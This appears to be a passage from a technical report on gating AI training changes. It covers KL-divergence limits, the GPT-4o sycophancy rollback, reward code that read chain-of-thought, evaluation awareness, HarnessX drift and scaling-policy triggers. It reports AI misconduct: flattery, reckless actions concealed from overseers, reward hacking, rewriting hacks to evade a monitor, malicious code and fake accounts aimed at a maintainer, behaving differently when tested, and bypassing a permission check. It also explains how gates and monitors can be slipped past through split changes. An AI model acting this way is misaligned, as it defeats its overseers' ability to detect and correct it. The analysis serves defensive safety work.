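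| Defence | Misaligned after bad legal advice | Misaligned after bad medical advice | Correct on arithmetic with swapped symbols | Correct on school mathematics after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 19.8 | 30.0 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 87.7 |
| Persona-vector steering | 1.0 | 0.2 | 34.9 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation | 16.5 | 9.8 | 34.6 | 91.0 |
| Added safe examples | 2.3 | 4.4 | 28.5 | 91.3 |

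The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the misalignment in both cases, but it prevented the model from learning arithmetic in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings. That task requires very different answers from the original model's, and the penalty discourages all differences, including useful ones. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the penalised model did slightly better than the unpenalised one. Persona-vector steering allowed the model to learn the arithmetic, but it left the reinforcement-learning model with a lower score than the 66.3% it had before training. All figures except those in the last column come from single runs.

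A penalty discourages divergence without capping it. For an outcome-defined bound, the developer would choose a sample of prompts and reject any model whose average divergence on them exceeded a tolerance *t*. This has an advantage over testing for particular behaviours. By a result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any kind of answer to a prompt can change by at most

√(KL(*x*)/2).

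If the divergence on a prompt is 0.02, the probability of any kind of answer to it, whether flattering or dangerous, can rise by at most 10 percentage points. The limit would apply even to behaviour that nobody had thought to test.

A bound on a new model's average divergence from the original applies only to the prompts in the sample, and an average can hide rare failures. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a cue, and the original model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 answers to those prompts. A new model that always misbehaves on them can have a divergence there of as little as ln 10,000, or about 9.2. If it behaves exactly as before on all other prompts, its average divergence is 0.0092, less than half a tolerance of 0.02. If the sample contains no prompts with the cue, the measured divergence is zero.

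Including prompts that resemble the training data would help, but a useful change should alter the answers to those prompts most. The developer would need a looser tolerance for them and tests of whether the new answers are good. The protection also may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that a little further training without the penalty is enough for misalignment to spread, so a later fine-tuning run would need its own limit.

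## Training changes that passed their tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in its tests, then withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them too readily. People, not AI agents, proposed the changes, but a gate for agents' proposals would depend on the same kinds of test. Anthropic has since disclosed a fault in its reward code that ordinary test scores would not reveal, and newer models have become better at telling a test from real use.

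### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to an excessive focus on short-term user feedback. The second and longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that together caused the problem.

A typical ChatGPT update combines many small changes to post-training. Engineers test each change separately, then put the changes together in one model and evaluate it for release. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each response, for example on whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The model's final behaviour depends on which signals are used and how heavily each is weighted.

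The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations). One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI gave no results from removing one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

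Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but an example with invented numbers shows how such changes can do harm together. Suppose the combined reward scores an honest answer 0.20 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces this margin by 0.08. Any one change leaves a margin of 0.12 and any two leave 0.04, so training still favours honesty. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher, and reinforcement learning makes flattery more common.

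OpenAI tested the combined model on fixed sets of questions, called offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy.

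No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Managers therefore had to weigh good scores and happy users against a few testers' unease. They released the update, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

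The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a great many were exposed in those few days.

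OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It planned an optional trial phase for some updates, in which volunteers would give feedback, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

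### Which limit would have caught it

Limits on hazardous knowledge and refusals would probably not have stopped the update, as in the earlier hypothetical case of data that taught a model to flatter users. A minimum score for user approval would have been counterproductive, because flattery can raise that score.

The obvious candidate is a limit on sycophancy itself. A developer could take a set of false claims and ask the model about each one twice, once neutrally and once with the user professing to believe it. The measure would be

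P(model endorses the claim | user believes it) − P(model endorses the claim | neutral question),

and the gate would reject an update that raised this difference by more than a set tolerance. That would catch agreement with factual mistakes, but not necessarily the encouragement of anger or impulsive decisions. Testing for those requires conversations about personal problems, some of them long and with memory switched on. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, and said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

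A limit on KL divergence, the general measure of changed answers described earlier, might have detected the shift without anyone testing for sycophancy specifically. But the update was supposed to change GPT-4o's default personality, so a limit tight enough to block the flattery would probably have blocked the intended changes too. KL divergence might have been more useful for choosing which conversations to review. A reviewer who read the ordinary conversations where the updated model differed most from the previous one would have had a good chance of noticing the flattery.

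The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. A rule that any tester's unease blocks a release would have stopped this update. How good that rule is depends on how often testers feel uneasy about harmless updates, which OpenAI does not report.

An input rule sending every new reward signal to human review would have covered the thumbs-up ratings. Review might not have changed the decision, because people had already designed the signal and judged it useful. The reviewer would have needed to ask which bad behaviour could also earn a high score. Flattery is an obvious answer when the signal is users' approval, particularly at a company that was already discussing it. The reviewer could then have insisted on the missing outcome test, a test for sycophancy before release.

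The rule would also have to apply to the signals' weights. If the weights add up to 1 and a new signal gets a weight of *w*, each existing weight falls to 1 − *w* times its former value, although nobody has edited it. Even then, the changes to memory and data would not have counted as changes to the reward. A reviewer who looked only at the ratings might have found them harmless, so the review has to cover everything that will go into the combined model.

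### Behaviour that appeared only in use

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a more recent case, involving an agent rather than a conversational model. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model in April 2026, sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases seemed to hide that they had done so. The most worrying examples came from complex work inside Anthropic, not from its test suite. The company had already begun using the model internally without knowing how much risk it posed. Anthropic had seen loosely similar reward hacking while monitoring training, but could not tell how it would carry over to real work.

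To correct the behaviour, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised the model for actions such as giving itself more access or destroying something in its way. Training on situations that resemble a test would make the test unreliable, so Anthropic keeps three sets of material separate. It compares possible fixes on a simple test that recreates the fault, and it takes the data for the fix from a different set of situations. It keeps its audits and its monitoring of real use out of both steps, so that it can still use them to check whether the fix worked.

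An envelope could impose the same separation on an agent. If the agent repairs a failed proposal by adding ordinary conversations, as in the previous section, the repaired version should undergo a final test that was not used in earlier attempts.

### Reward code that read the model's reasoning

The same report discloses an error in the training process itself. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers and monitoring software check these steps for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. Reward code should normally score only the model's answer and actions. If it also reads the reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not its actions improve.

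A technical error let the reward code for some of Mythos Preview's training tasks read the chain of thought. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a task), all of them in operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the chain of thought reached a preference model, which is trained to judge which responses people would prefer. The error also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

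Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's published report on that model, for an earlier, separate error. It exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AI safely, also cites an Anthropic risk report on exposure during the training of the older Claude Opus 4. In that case, Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to keep reasoning away from the reward, which would have left checks with no settled rule to enforce.

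### Why test scores would not reveal the error

Suppose a monitor searches a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. If the model misbehaves in a share *m* of tasks, and its reasoning discloses a share *d* of those cases, the monitor can find at most

*o* = *m* × *d*.

Suppose a baseline model misbehaves in 4% of tasks and discloses 90% of those cases, so the monitor finds misconduct in 3.6% of tasks. A training error halves disclosure to 45% without changing how often the model misbehaves. The monitor then finds misconduct in only 1.8% of tasks, so the gate would accept the faulty change as a large improvement. The error altered the measuring instrument, as a change to the drug company's near-infrared analyser would.

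Comparison with an earlier model may not help either. The natural baseline for Mythos Preview is its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, but the same error had affected Opus 4.6's training. If both models disclosed less than they would have without the error, the difference in disclosure between them could be close to zero.

It is unclear how much the error changed Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. But it was also much more capable in general, which might explain the increase. In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's mathematical reasoning with a paraphrase and found that the model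 solved problems just as well, so it was probably not hiding a code in the wording. The company says it has little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning is a complete account of the model's thinking, and it relies on other evidence for much of its safety case.

Redwood Research doubts that the accidents are the main reason Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than they might. The models sometimes do part of their thinking in the answer, which the reward code is supposed to read, and habits learned there may spread to the private reasoning. Flaws can also pass from one model to the next, because Anthropic begins this stage of training with transcripts from earlier models. A rule that keeps reasoning away from reward code would therefore remove only part of the pressure. Other developers face the problem too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the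 British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Checking what the reward code receives

Although the effects of the error are hard to measure, its cause is easy to look for. A reviewer can inspect exactly what text the reward code receives. If a share *q* of episodes is faulty and the reviewer reads *n* episodes at random, the chance of coming across at least one faulty episode is

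1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Redwood Research suggests reading 100 episodes. With 8% of episodes faulty, a sample of that size has a 99.98% chance of including at least one, though the reviewer must know that exposed reasoning is a fault to recognize it. For an error in 0.01% of episodes, the chance is only about 1%, and the reviewer would need to read about 30,000 episodes to raise it to 95%. Reading a few episodes from every group of training tasks would help catch errors confined to one group. Reading more episodes from the end of training would also help, because a small error may have more influence there.

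Redwood also proposes a test that software can run on a large scale. Let *x* be a task, *z* the model's reasoning, and *y* its answer and actions. Reward code that ignores the reasoning must satisfy

*r*(*x*, *z*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *z*′, *y*)

for any substitute reasoning *z*′. The developer takes recorded episodes, swaps the reasoning, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the reward changes. Some reward code uses a language model whose scores vary slightly anyway, so the developer must first measure that variation. The test needs example episodes, but these can come from an older model, so the developer can run it before training the new one. A still simpler measure is to delete the reasoning from the record before any reward code can read it.

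Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would take a couple of person-weeks to set up. These are an outsider's guesses, but even several times that effort would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. For an envelope, it would make sense to run the swap test on every proposal that affects reward code or the format of training records, however minor the edit looks.

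Input checks also miss problems. Anthropic already examines its training tasks for faulty rewards before using them and has repaired many, but some faulty tasks still got through. During training, a monitor checks for reward hacking. When Anthropic tested a key part of the monitor on known hacks, that part flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of detected hacks so that the monitor would be less likely to flag them. A single rewrite never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe issue. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers this second setting unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against the monitor. An agent that may resubmit a rejected change without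 limit, and gets a detailed explanation each time, would be in much the same position as Mythos Preview in the second setting, so the gate should limit both the number of attempts and the detail of its feedback.

### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead when the reward code works correctly. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by UK AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm. UK AISI then studied whether other models would do the same and released the results in October.

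Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, gave eight models simulated security challenges in 100 scenarios. In each scenario, the model could try to gain an advantage by attacking someone uninvolved in the challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to such a person in 60% of runs. The rate was much lower for later Anthropic models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

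Each of the later models would easily pass a gate based on those figures alone. But their reasoning also mentioned much more often that they might be in a test of alignment (whether they would behave as intended). Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the later models had become better behaved or only better at recognising the test.

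Counting how often models mention being tested understates how often they can recognise a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs its reasoning stated, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might therefore have acted differently on the real internet.

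Asking a model what it would do is not a reliable substitute for testing what it does. In a reconstruction of the July incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person, yet with all 16 pieces it continued the attack in every run. The model would have passed a limit based on its answers despite continuing the attack.

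Anthropic checks a model's internal states, as well as its writing, for signs that it recognises a test. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports an audit that used interpretability tools to read those internal states. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the audit's main finding that in 43% of transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. These figures are based on internal signs rather than the model's statements, and a judge model assigns the scores. As cheema objects, the card gives little evidence of how much the recognition changed the behaviour, or in which direction.

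### What recognition does to a limit on drift

A limit on behavioural drift compares test results for two models. Let *u* be a model's true rate of misbehaviour in real use, and *g* the amount by which the test overstates or understates it. The measured change is then

(*u*₁ + *g*₁) − (*u*₀ + *g*₀) = (*u*₁ − *u*₀) + (*g*₁ − *g*₀),

where 0 stands for the baseline and 1 for the new model. If the test distorts both models' results equally, the error cancels out. If the new model is better at recognising tests, it doesn't.

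*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that suggests how large the difference can be. The task tempted a model to take an improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs, or 53% when the prompt stated that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.2, the rates were 34% and 7%. The rate therefore fell by 23 percentage points without the statement and by 46 with it. The results are tentative and come from a single environment. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task that had a weak grader but was not built as a trap.

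Fable 5.2's two rates also show how much drift a test could hide. Suppose a baseline model takes the shortcut 34% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test and 7% when it does, and that it recognises 20% of tests. Its measured rate is 28.6%. Suppose a training change then raises recognition to 60% of tests, while the rate on recognised tests stays at 7%. The rate on unrecognised tests could climb from 34% to 61% and the measured rate would still be 28.6%, so the change would pass even if the test allowed no increase in the measured rate.

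Recognizing a test does not always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one moved its results substantially, in opposite directions. The Fable experiment is consistent with this, because its added line described what the benchmark measured. A gate can therefore reject a harmless change because the new model has misunderstood the test.

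Developers can measure part of the distortion. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to recognising a test and reran its automated audits. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly going along with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. A gate could require the same comparison for the baseline and the changed model, and require new tests if recognition rises sharply. Training a model to lower its recognition rate would be risky, since it might learn to show fewer signs of recognition while still recognising the tests.

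Input rules can help keep a model from becoming familiar with its tests. Redwood Research warns that training on examples that resemble the traps used in testing might make a model better at spotting those traps. Anthropic marks its public test sets so that it can exclude them from training, and says it built no close copies of its alignment tests for use in training. An agent that generates its own training tasks would need the same restriction, and someone other than the agent would have to check whether the tasks resemble the tests.

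OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with adversarial audits and with monitoring during training and deployment. Anthropic's main safeguard against a model recognising tests is monitored use by its own staff. This use is real work, so there is no test to recognise, but it is less varied than a test suite and may never include the rare situations in which a model behaves worst. It also produces evidence only once the changed model is in use, so an envelope that relies on it has to limit what the model can reach in the meantime and keep the previous version ready to restore.

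## HarnessX: small accepted edits that add up

Restoring the previous version repairs a fault only if the latest change caused it. Damage can also build up over many changes, each too small for the gate to detect. One example is HarnessX, a system published in June 2026 that edits its own harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model. The model's weights stay fixed.

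Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *HarnessX*. In each round, a model attempts every task in a fixed set twice. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, analyzes the failures, proposes up to four edits to the harness and reviews them. A fixed program then accepts or rejects the edits. Over up to 15 rounds, this process raised scores for 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 14.5 percentage points on average. The gains were all measured on the same tasks the system used to choose its edits.

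### A gate with two attempts per task

The gate rejects any edit that loses a previously solved task, and a task counts as solved if either attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving the task is

1 − (1 − *p*)².

If an edit lowers *p* from 95% to 70%, the chance of solving the task falls only from 99.75% to 91%, so the gate will usually miss the damage to that task. A further fall in *p* to 45% lowers the chance to about 70%. The first 25-point drop in *p* lowers the measured score by about 9 points and the second by about 21, so damage can stay nearly hidden at first and then appear suddenly.

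Taken literally, the rule would also block many harmless edits. With 100 solved tasks and a 90% success rate per attempt, an unchanged harness would fail at least one of them 63% of the time. The settings include a noise threshold, which ignores changes of up to 5% in the number of tasks solved in a round. Chen and colleagues do not explain how this threshold fits with a rule against losing any task.

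### Six reminders

The failure occurred on a benchmark of customer-service conversations for a telecoms company, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to follow company policy. In each of rounds 2 to 6, HarnessX added another reminder to the harness, and all five edits passed the gate. The score rose from 89.5% to 100% in round 4, then fell to 94.7% by round 6 as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. The reviewing model flagged that all five edits were of one type. It still approved a sixth, because its predictions had mostly come true and it had no regressions on record. The score then fell by 14.0 points to 80.7%, below its level before the first reminder.

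Chen and colleagues blame the two-attempt measure, which they say missed small losses of reliability. That explains the slow damage better than the final drop, in which many solved tasks must have failed both attempts. Another reason may be that some losses were evidently noticed only after an edit was adopted, since the planning model is instructed to read a list of tasks that got worse after the previous round's edit.

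GPT-5.4's score on GAIA, a set of 103 research questions, declined for longer. It peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and ended at 49.5%. In a second run, HarnessX kept several versions of the harness, sent each task to the version that had done best on similar ones, and tested each edit only on the tasks assigned to the version being edited. This run ended at its peak, 87.4%. A single general-purpose model is harder to divide this way.

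### What carries over to model weights

These failures occurred in a harness. Conflicting written instructions caused the telecoms failure, and anyone could read and delete them, whereas training leaves no such list of rules in a model's weights.

The method of comparison does carry over to weight updates. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how accepted model versions become the reference for later comparisons in reinforcement learning. If each version may be slightly worse than the last, losses can accumulate in weights too. It is unclear how often this happens. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) treats whether safety properties survive long sequences of varied updates as an open question.

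An experiment on weights did find damage that stayed hidden and then appeared. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. When the copies reasoned before answering, they behaved like a copy trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, their behaviour worsened steadily as the share rose. Although these were separate training runs rather than successive updates, a gate that tested only with reasoning on would have missed most of the change. A single score could also hide the drift, as with emergent misalignment. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, two shifted clearly but the overall score didn't move.

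### Which version to compare with

Suppose a gate allows each change to lower a score by at most 0.5 points compared with the last accepted version. Twenty changes that each cost 0.4 points all pass, and the score falls by 8 points. If *s*ᵢ is the score after change *i* and *t* is the tolerance, the total loss after *n* changes is

*s*₀ − *s*ₙ = Σ (*s*ᵢ₋₁ − *s*ᵢ) ≤ *nt*.

With *n* = 20 accepted edits and an allowed loss of *t* = 0.5 points per edit, the gate permits a total loss of up to 10 points. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) derive a similar bound in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* and note that the allowances accumulate. An agent could exploit this by splitting one harmful change into twenty smaller ones, as a developer might split a change to stay under a compute limit.

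The table compares four rules, assuming exact scores. In the first case, the agent proposes twenty changes that each lower the score by 0.4 points. In the second, it proposes a change that raises the score by 6 points, followed by the same twenty changes. The figures are final scores relative to the original version.

| Rule | Twenty losses | Gain of 6, then twenty losses |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5 below the last accepted version | −8.0 | −2.0 |
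| At most 0.5 below the original version | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| At most 0.5 below every accepted version | −0.4 | +5.6 |
| At most 0.5 per change and 2 in total, with no credit for gains | −2.0 | +4.0 |

A fixed baseline prevents the slow decline, but after an improvement it allows later changes to undo the gain. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated both problems in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Their simulated classifiers had two scores, one for correctly identifying ill people and one for healthy people, with a tolerance of 5 points on each. In one simulation, every proposal lost 2.5 points on one score and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between them, so two such changes lowered both scores by 1.25 points. A gate that compared each proposal only with the last approved version let both scores decline significantly, which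 drug researchers call bio-creep. In another simulation, where proposals improved and then alternately worsened and recovered, the gate with a fixed baseline made the most errors.

Requiring each proposal to be acceptable against all approved versions controlled bio-creep. However, one lucky score can then block later improvements, as in autoresearch. The rule also blocks any change that lowers the score on one test by 0.6 points, even if it brings a large benefit elsewhere.

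A total budget is more flexible. The agent can use its 2 points on a few worthwhile trade-offs, and using them up can trigger human review. Resetting the budget or the baseline gives the agent a new allowance, so it must not be able to reset either one itself. The budget also has to cover separate groups of tasks, not just the average. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total change on individual tasks, counting gains as well as losses.

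An input-defined bound can slow the accumulation. *RRSI* (2026) limits the number of separate edits in each round and also selects edits by their results. Capping the number of changes between full reviews would limit *n* in the formula above, and therefore the largest loss that could occur before the next review.

### How many questions a small tolerance needs

Test scores are noisy, so no gate can apply these rules exactly. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

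√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions, this is about 1.3 points, already more than twice the tolerance of 0.5 points.

Suppose a developer wants to detect a true fall of *δ* = 0.5 points with 80% probability, using a test that raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. If each version answers a separate random sample of questions, the number needed per version is

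*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*²,

or about 79,000. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With only 1,000 questions per version, the same test would detect the fall about 9% of the time, little more often than it raises a false alarm. Even a gap of 2 points on a benchmark of a few thousand questions is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026).

Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number needed, because hard questions are then hard for both. Only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong reveal a difference. If these make up a share *q* of the test, the number of questions is approximately

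*n* = 6.18 × *q*/*δ*².

With separate samples, the equivalent of *q* is 0.32, which gives 79,000 again. If the two versions differ on 10% of questions, about 24,700 questions are enough, and if they differ on 4%, about 9,900 are. The standard test for such pairs is McNemar's, named in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). It checks whether the questions on which the versions differ favour one version more than chance would explain.

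The share *q* rarely reaches zero, because a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. Kaplan cites self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Comparing an unchanged model with itself is therefore a useful check on the gate. Sampling several answers to each question also helps. It reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5 in a worked example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

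A large accumulated loss takes far fewer questions to detect than the small loss from a single change. Detecting a fall of 8 points from the original version takes only about 350 questions per version, even with separate samples. A developer who can't measure each change precisely can still compare the current version with a fixed baseline after every few changes.

The developer also has to choose what happens when the evidence is unclear. A gate that accepts a change unless it finds a significant fall will pass most changes that cause small losses. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) instead treats a change as unacceptable until the data show otherwise. Under that rule, a change with no effect needs the same 79,000 questions to have an 80% chance of passing, because the test must rule out a loss of 0.5 points. With fewer questions, the developer has to accept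 a looser tolerance or reject more harmless changes.

### Using the same questions again

These calculations assume that the proposed change doesn't depend on the test questions. HarnessX breaks this assumption by scoring the same tasks every round and giving the editing model detailed records of each failure. An edit can then succeed by fitting quirks of the test, such as an odd phrase that appears in three questions. Some edits also exploit the checker. One accepted edit raised a GAIA score from 74.8% to 79.6%, but some of the newly solved tasks passed only because of regularities in how the checker read answers.

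In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested another harness-editing method on 89 command-line tasks. When the tasks' own tests guided the edits, average success rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. Making five ordinary attempts and keeping one that passed gave 82.0%. They also found that the gains from editing generalised poorly to held-out tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several studies in which such gains shrank or vanished on new tasks.

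The most direct remedy is to use fresh questions for every decision. Wei and colleagues note that keeping a test secret isn't enough if its results still guide later proposals. They give an acceptance rule for fresh samples that makes no assumption about how much results vary. HarnessX has four candidates a round for 15 rounds. With 1,000 fresh tasks each round, and allowing a 5% chance of any error, the rule would require a candidate to beat the current version by about 12 points. Paired tests that use the measured variation need far less data, but twenty decisions at 9,900 questions each would still use almost 200,000 questions.

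Reusing a test set is safer when the agent learns less from each result. If the gate returns only "accept" or "reject", there are about a million (2²⁰) possible submissions over 20 rounds, and the developer can set a margin that covers all of them. By the same kind of worst-case bound, this takes a test set about 2.8 times as large as the one needed for each fresh test, whereas fresh tests would take 20 sets. If the gate instead returns an exact score out of 1,000, there are so many possible submissions that the reused set must be about 22 times as large, so reuse saves no data.

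Even with fresh questions, the chance of a false acceptance grows with the number of tests. If each of 15 independent tests has a 5% chance of accepting a bad change, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 54%. Feng and colleagues therefore give the gate an error budget, for example a total of 20% over a window of 15 time points. Split equally among 15 tests, that allows about 1.3% each. They combine the budget with sequential tests, which examine new data in batches and can approve a clearly good change early. Each look at the data uses part of that test's allowance, so looking often doesn't raise the total error.

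Input-defined bounds can block some of the edits that fit a test too closely. *HarnessCompass* (2026) rejects edits that mention a particular task or contain code triggered by words found only in certain tasks. A similar check for training data would search it for test questions, as in NVIDIA's search, but wouldn't find a setting that happened to suit the test.

### What rollback can undo

HarnessX saves a version to return to with every accepted edit. But removing only the sixth reminder would presumably have brought the telecoms score back to 94.7%, not 100%. The actual repair replaced all the reminders, and the score reached 99.1% by round 9. In the example of twenty small losses, undoing the last change recovers only 0.4 of the 8 points lost. Returning to the original version recovers all 8 but also discards every useful change made since.

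An engineer can often delete one old edit from a harness and keep the later ones, if they don't depend on it. Weights are harder to repair because all later training started from the altered model. The developer would usually have to return to a checkpoint from before the bad change and repeat the later training. This requires keeping old checkpoints and the data, code and settings used after them.

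Rollback also doesn't undo the faulty version's effects on other models. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that saves a way around a permission check as a reusable skill. A model later trained on the agent's work may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the original skill won't remove it from that model. In a training pipeline, a faulty model may have written training data or graded another model's answers. A developer therefore needs a record of which datasets and models each version helped produce, especially since subliminal learning can pass on a trait through data that looks harmless.

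Actions outside the pipeline may be impossible to reverse. Wei and colleagues note that restoring a robot's software changes its future movements but doesn't heal an injury, and that restoring a clinical system can't recover a missed chance to treat a patient. They recommend keeping authorisation checks and physical limits where the system can't edit them. Rollback also doesn't make a test reusable. If the agent still has the results from a withdrawn version, its next proposal needs to be tested on new questions.

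## When to reassess a frontier model: compute or capability

Small changes can add up unnoticed between full assessments, so a developer needs triggers for reassessment. Frontier developers and regulators already base some triggers on an input, usually training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and others on a rise in capability. Anthropic began with numerical triggers in 2023 and now relies mostly on its own judgement, while the European Commission has chosen a fixed fraction of training compute.

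### Anthropic's triggers since 2023

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It also required tests every three months, because fine-tuning and new tools can make a model more capable without another large training run.

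That version called for a sixfold buffer, also in effective compute, between the level at which the tests gave warning and the dangerous level. With a test at every fourfold rise, a model just below the warning level could grow fourfold before the next test and still fall short of the dangerous level.

Anthropic loosened these rules in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later edition with the same triggers, required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. A model met this standard if it had either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other post-training improvements. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the executive in charge of the policy could still order it.

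Anthropic (2026) says that it finished one round of tests three days late and that it lengthened the interval to prevent rushed work. It had also failed to design the tests in one domain around the sixfold buffer, because its methods did not let it predict with confidence how much a model would improve with scale. The new policy replaced the buffer with informal forecasts. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates developers' safety policies, called the 2024 revision a step backwards, saying it replaced precise commitments with qualitative ones.

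The six-month rule has another weakness when agents do the research. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no measure of the cumulative effect of post-training improvements. If agents double the pace of those improvements, six months brings as much progress as a year did before, or four times what the original three-month interval allowed.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, has no compute trigger. The table compares it with the earlier rules.

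| Version | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
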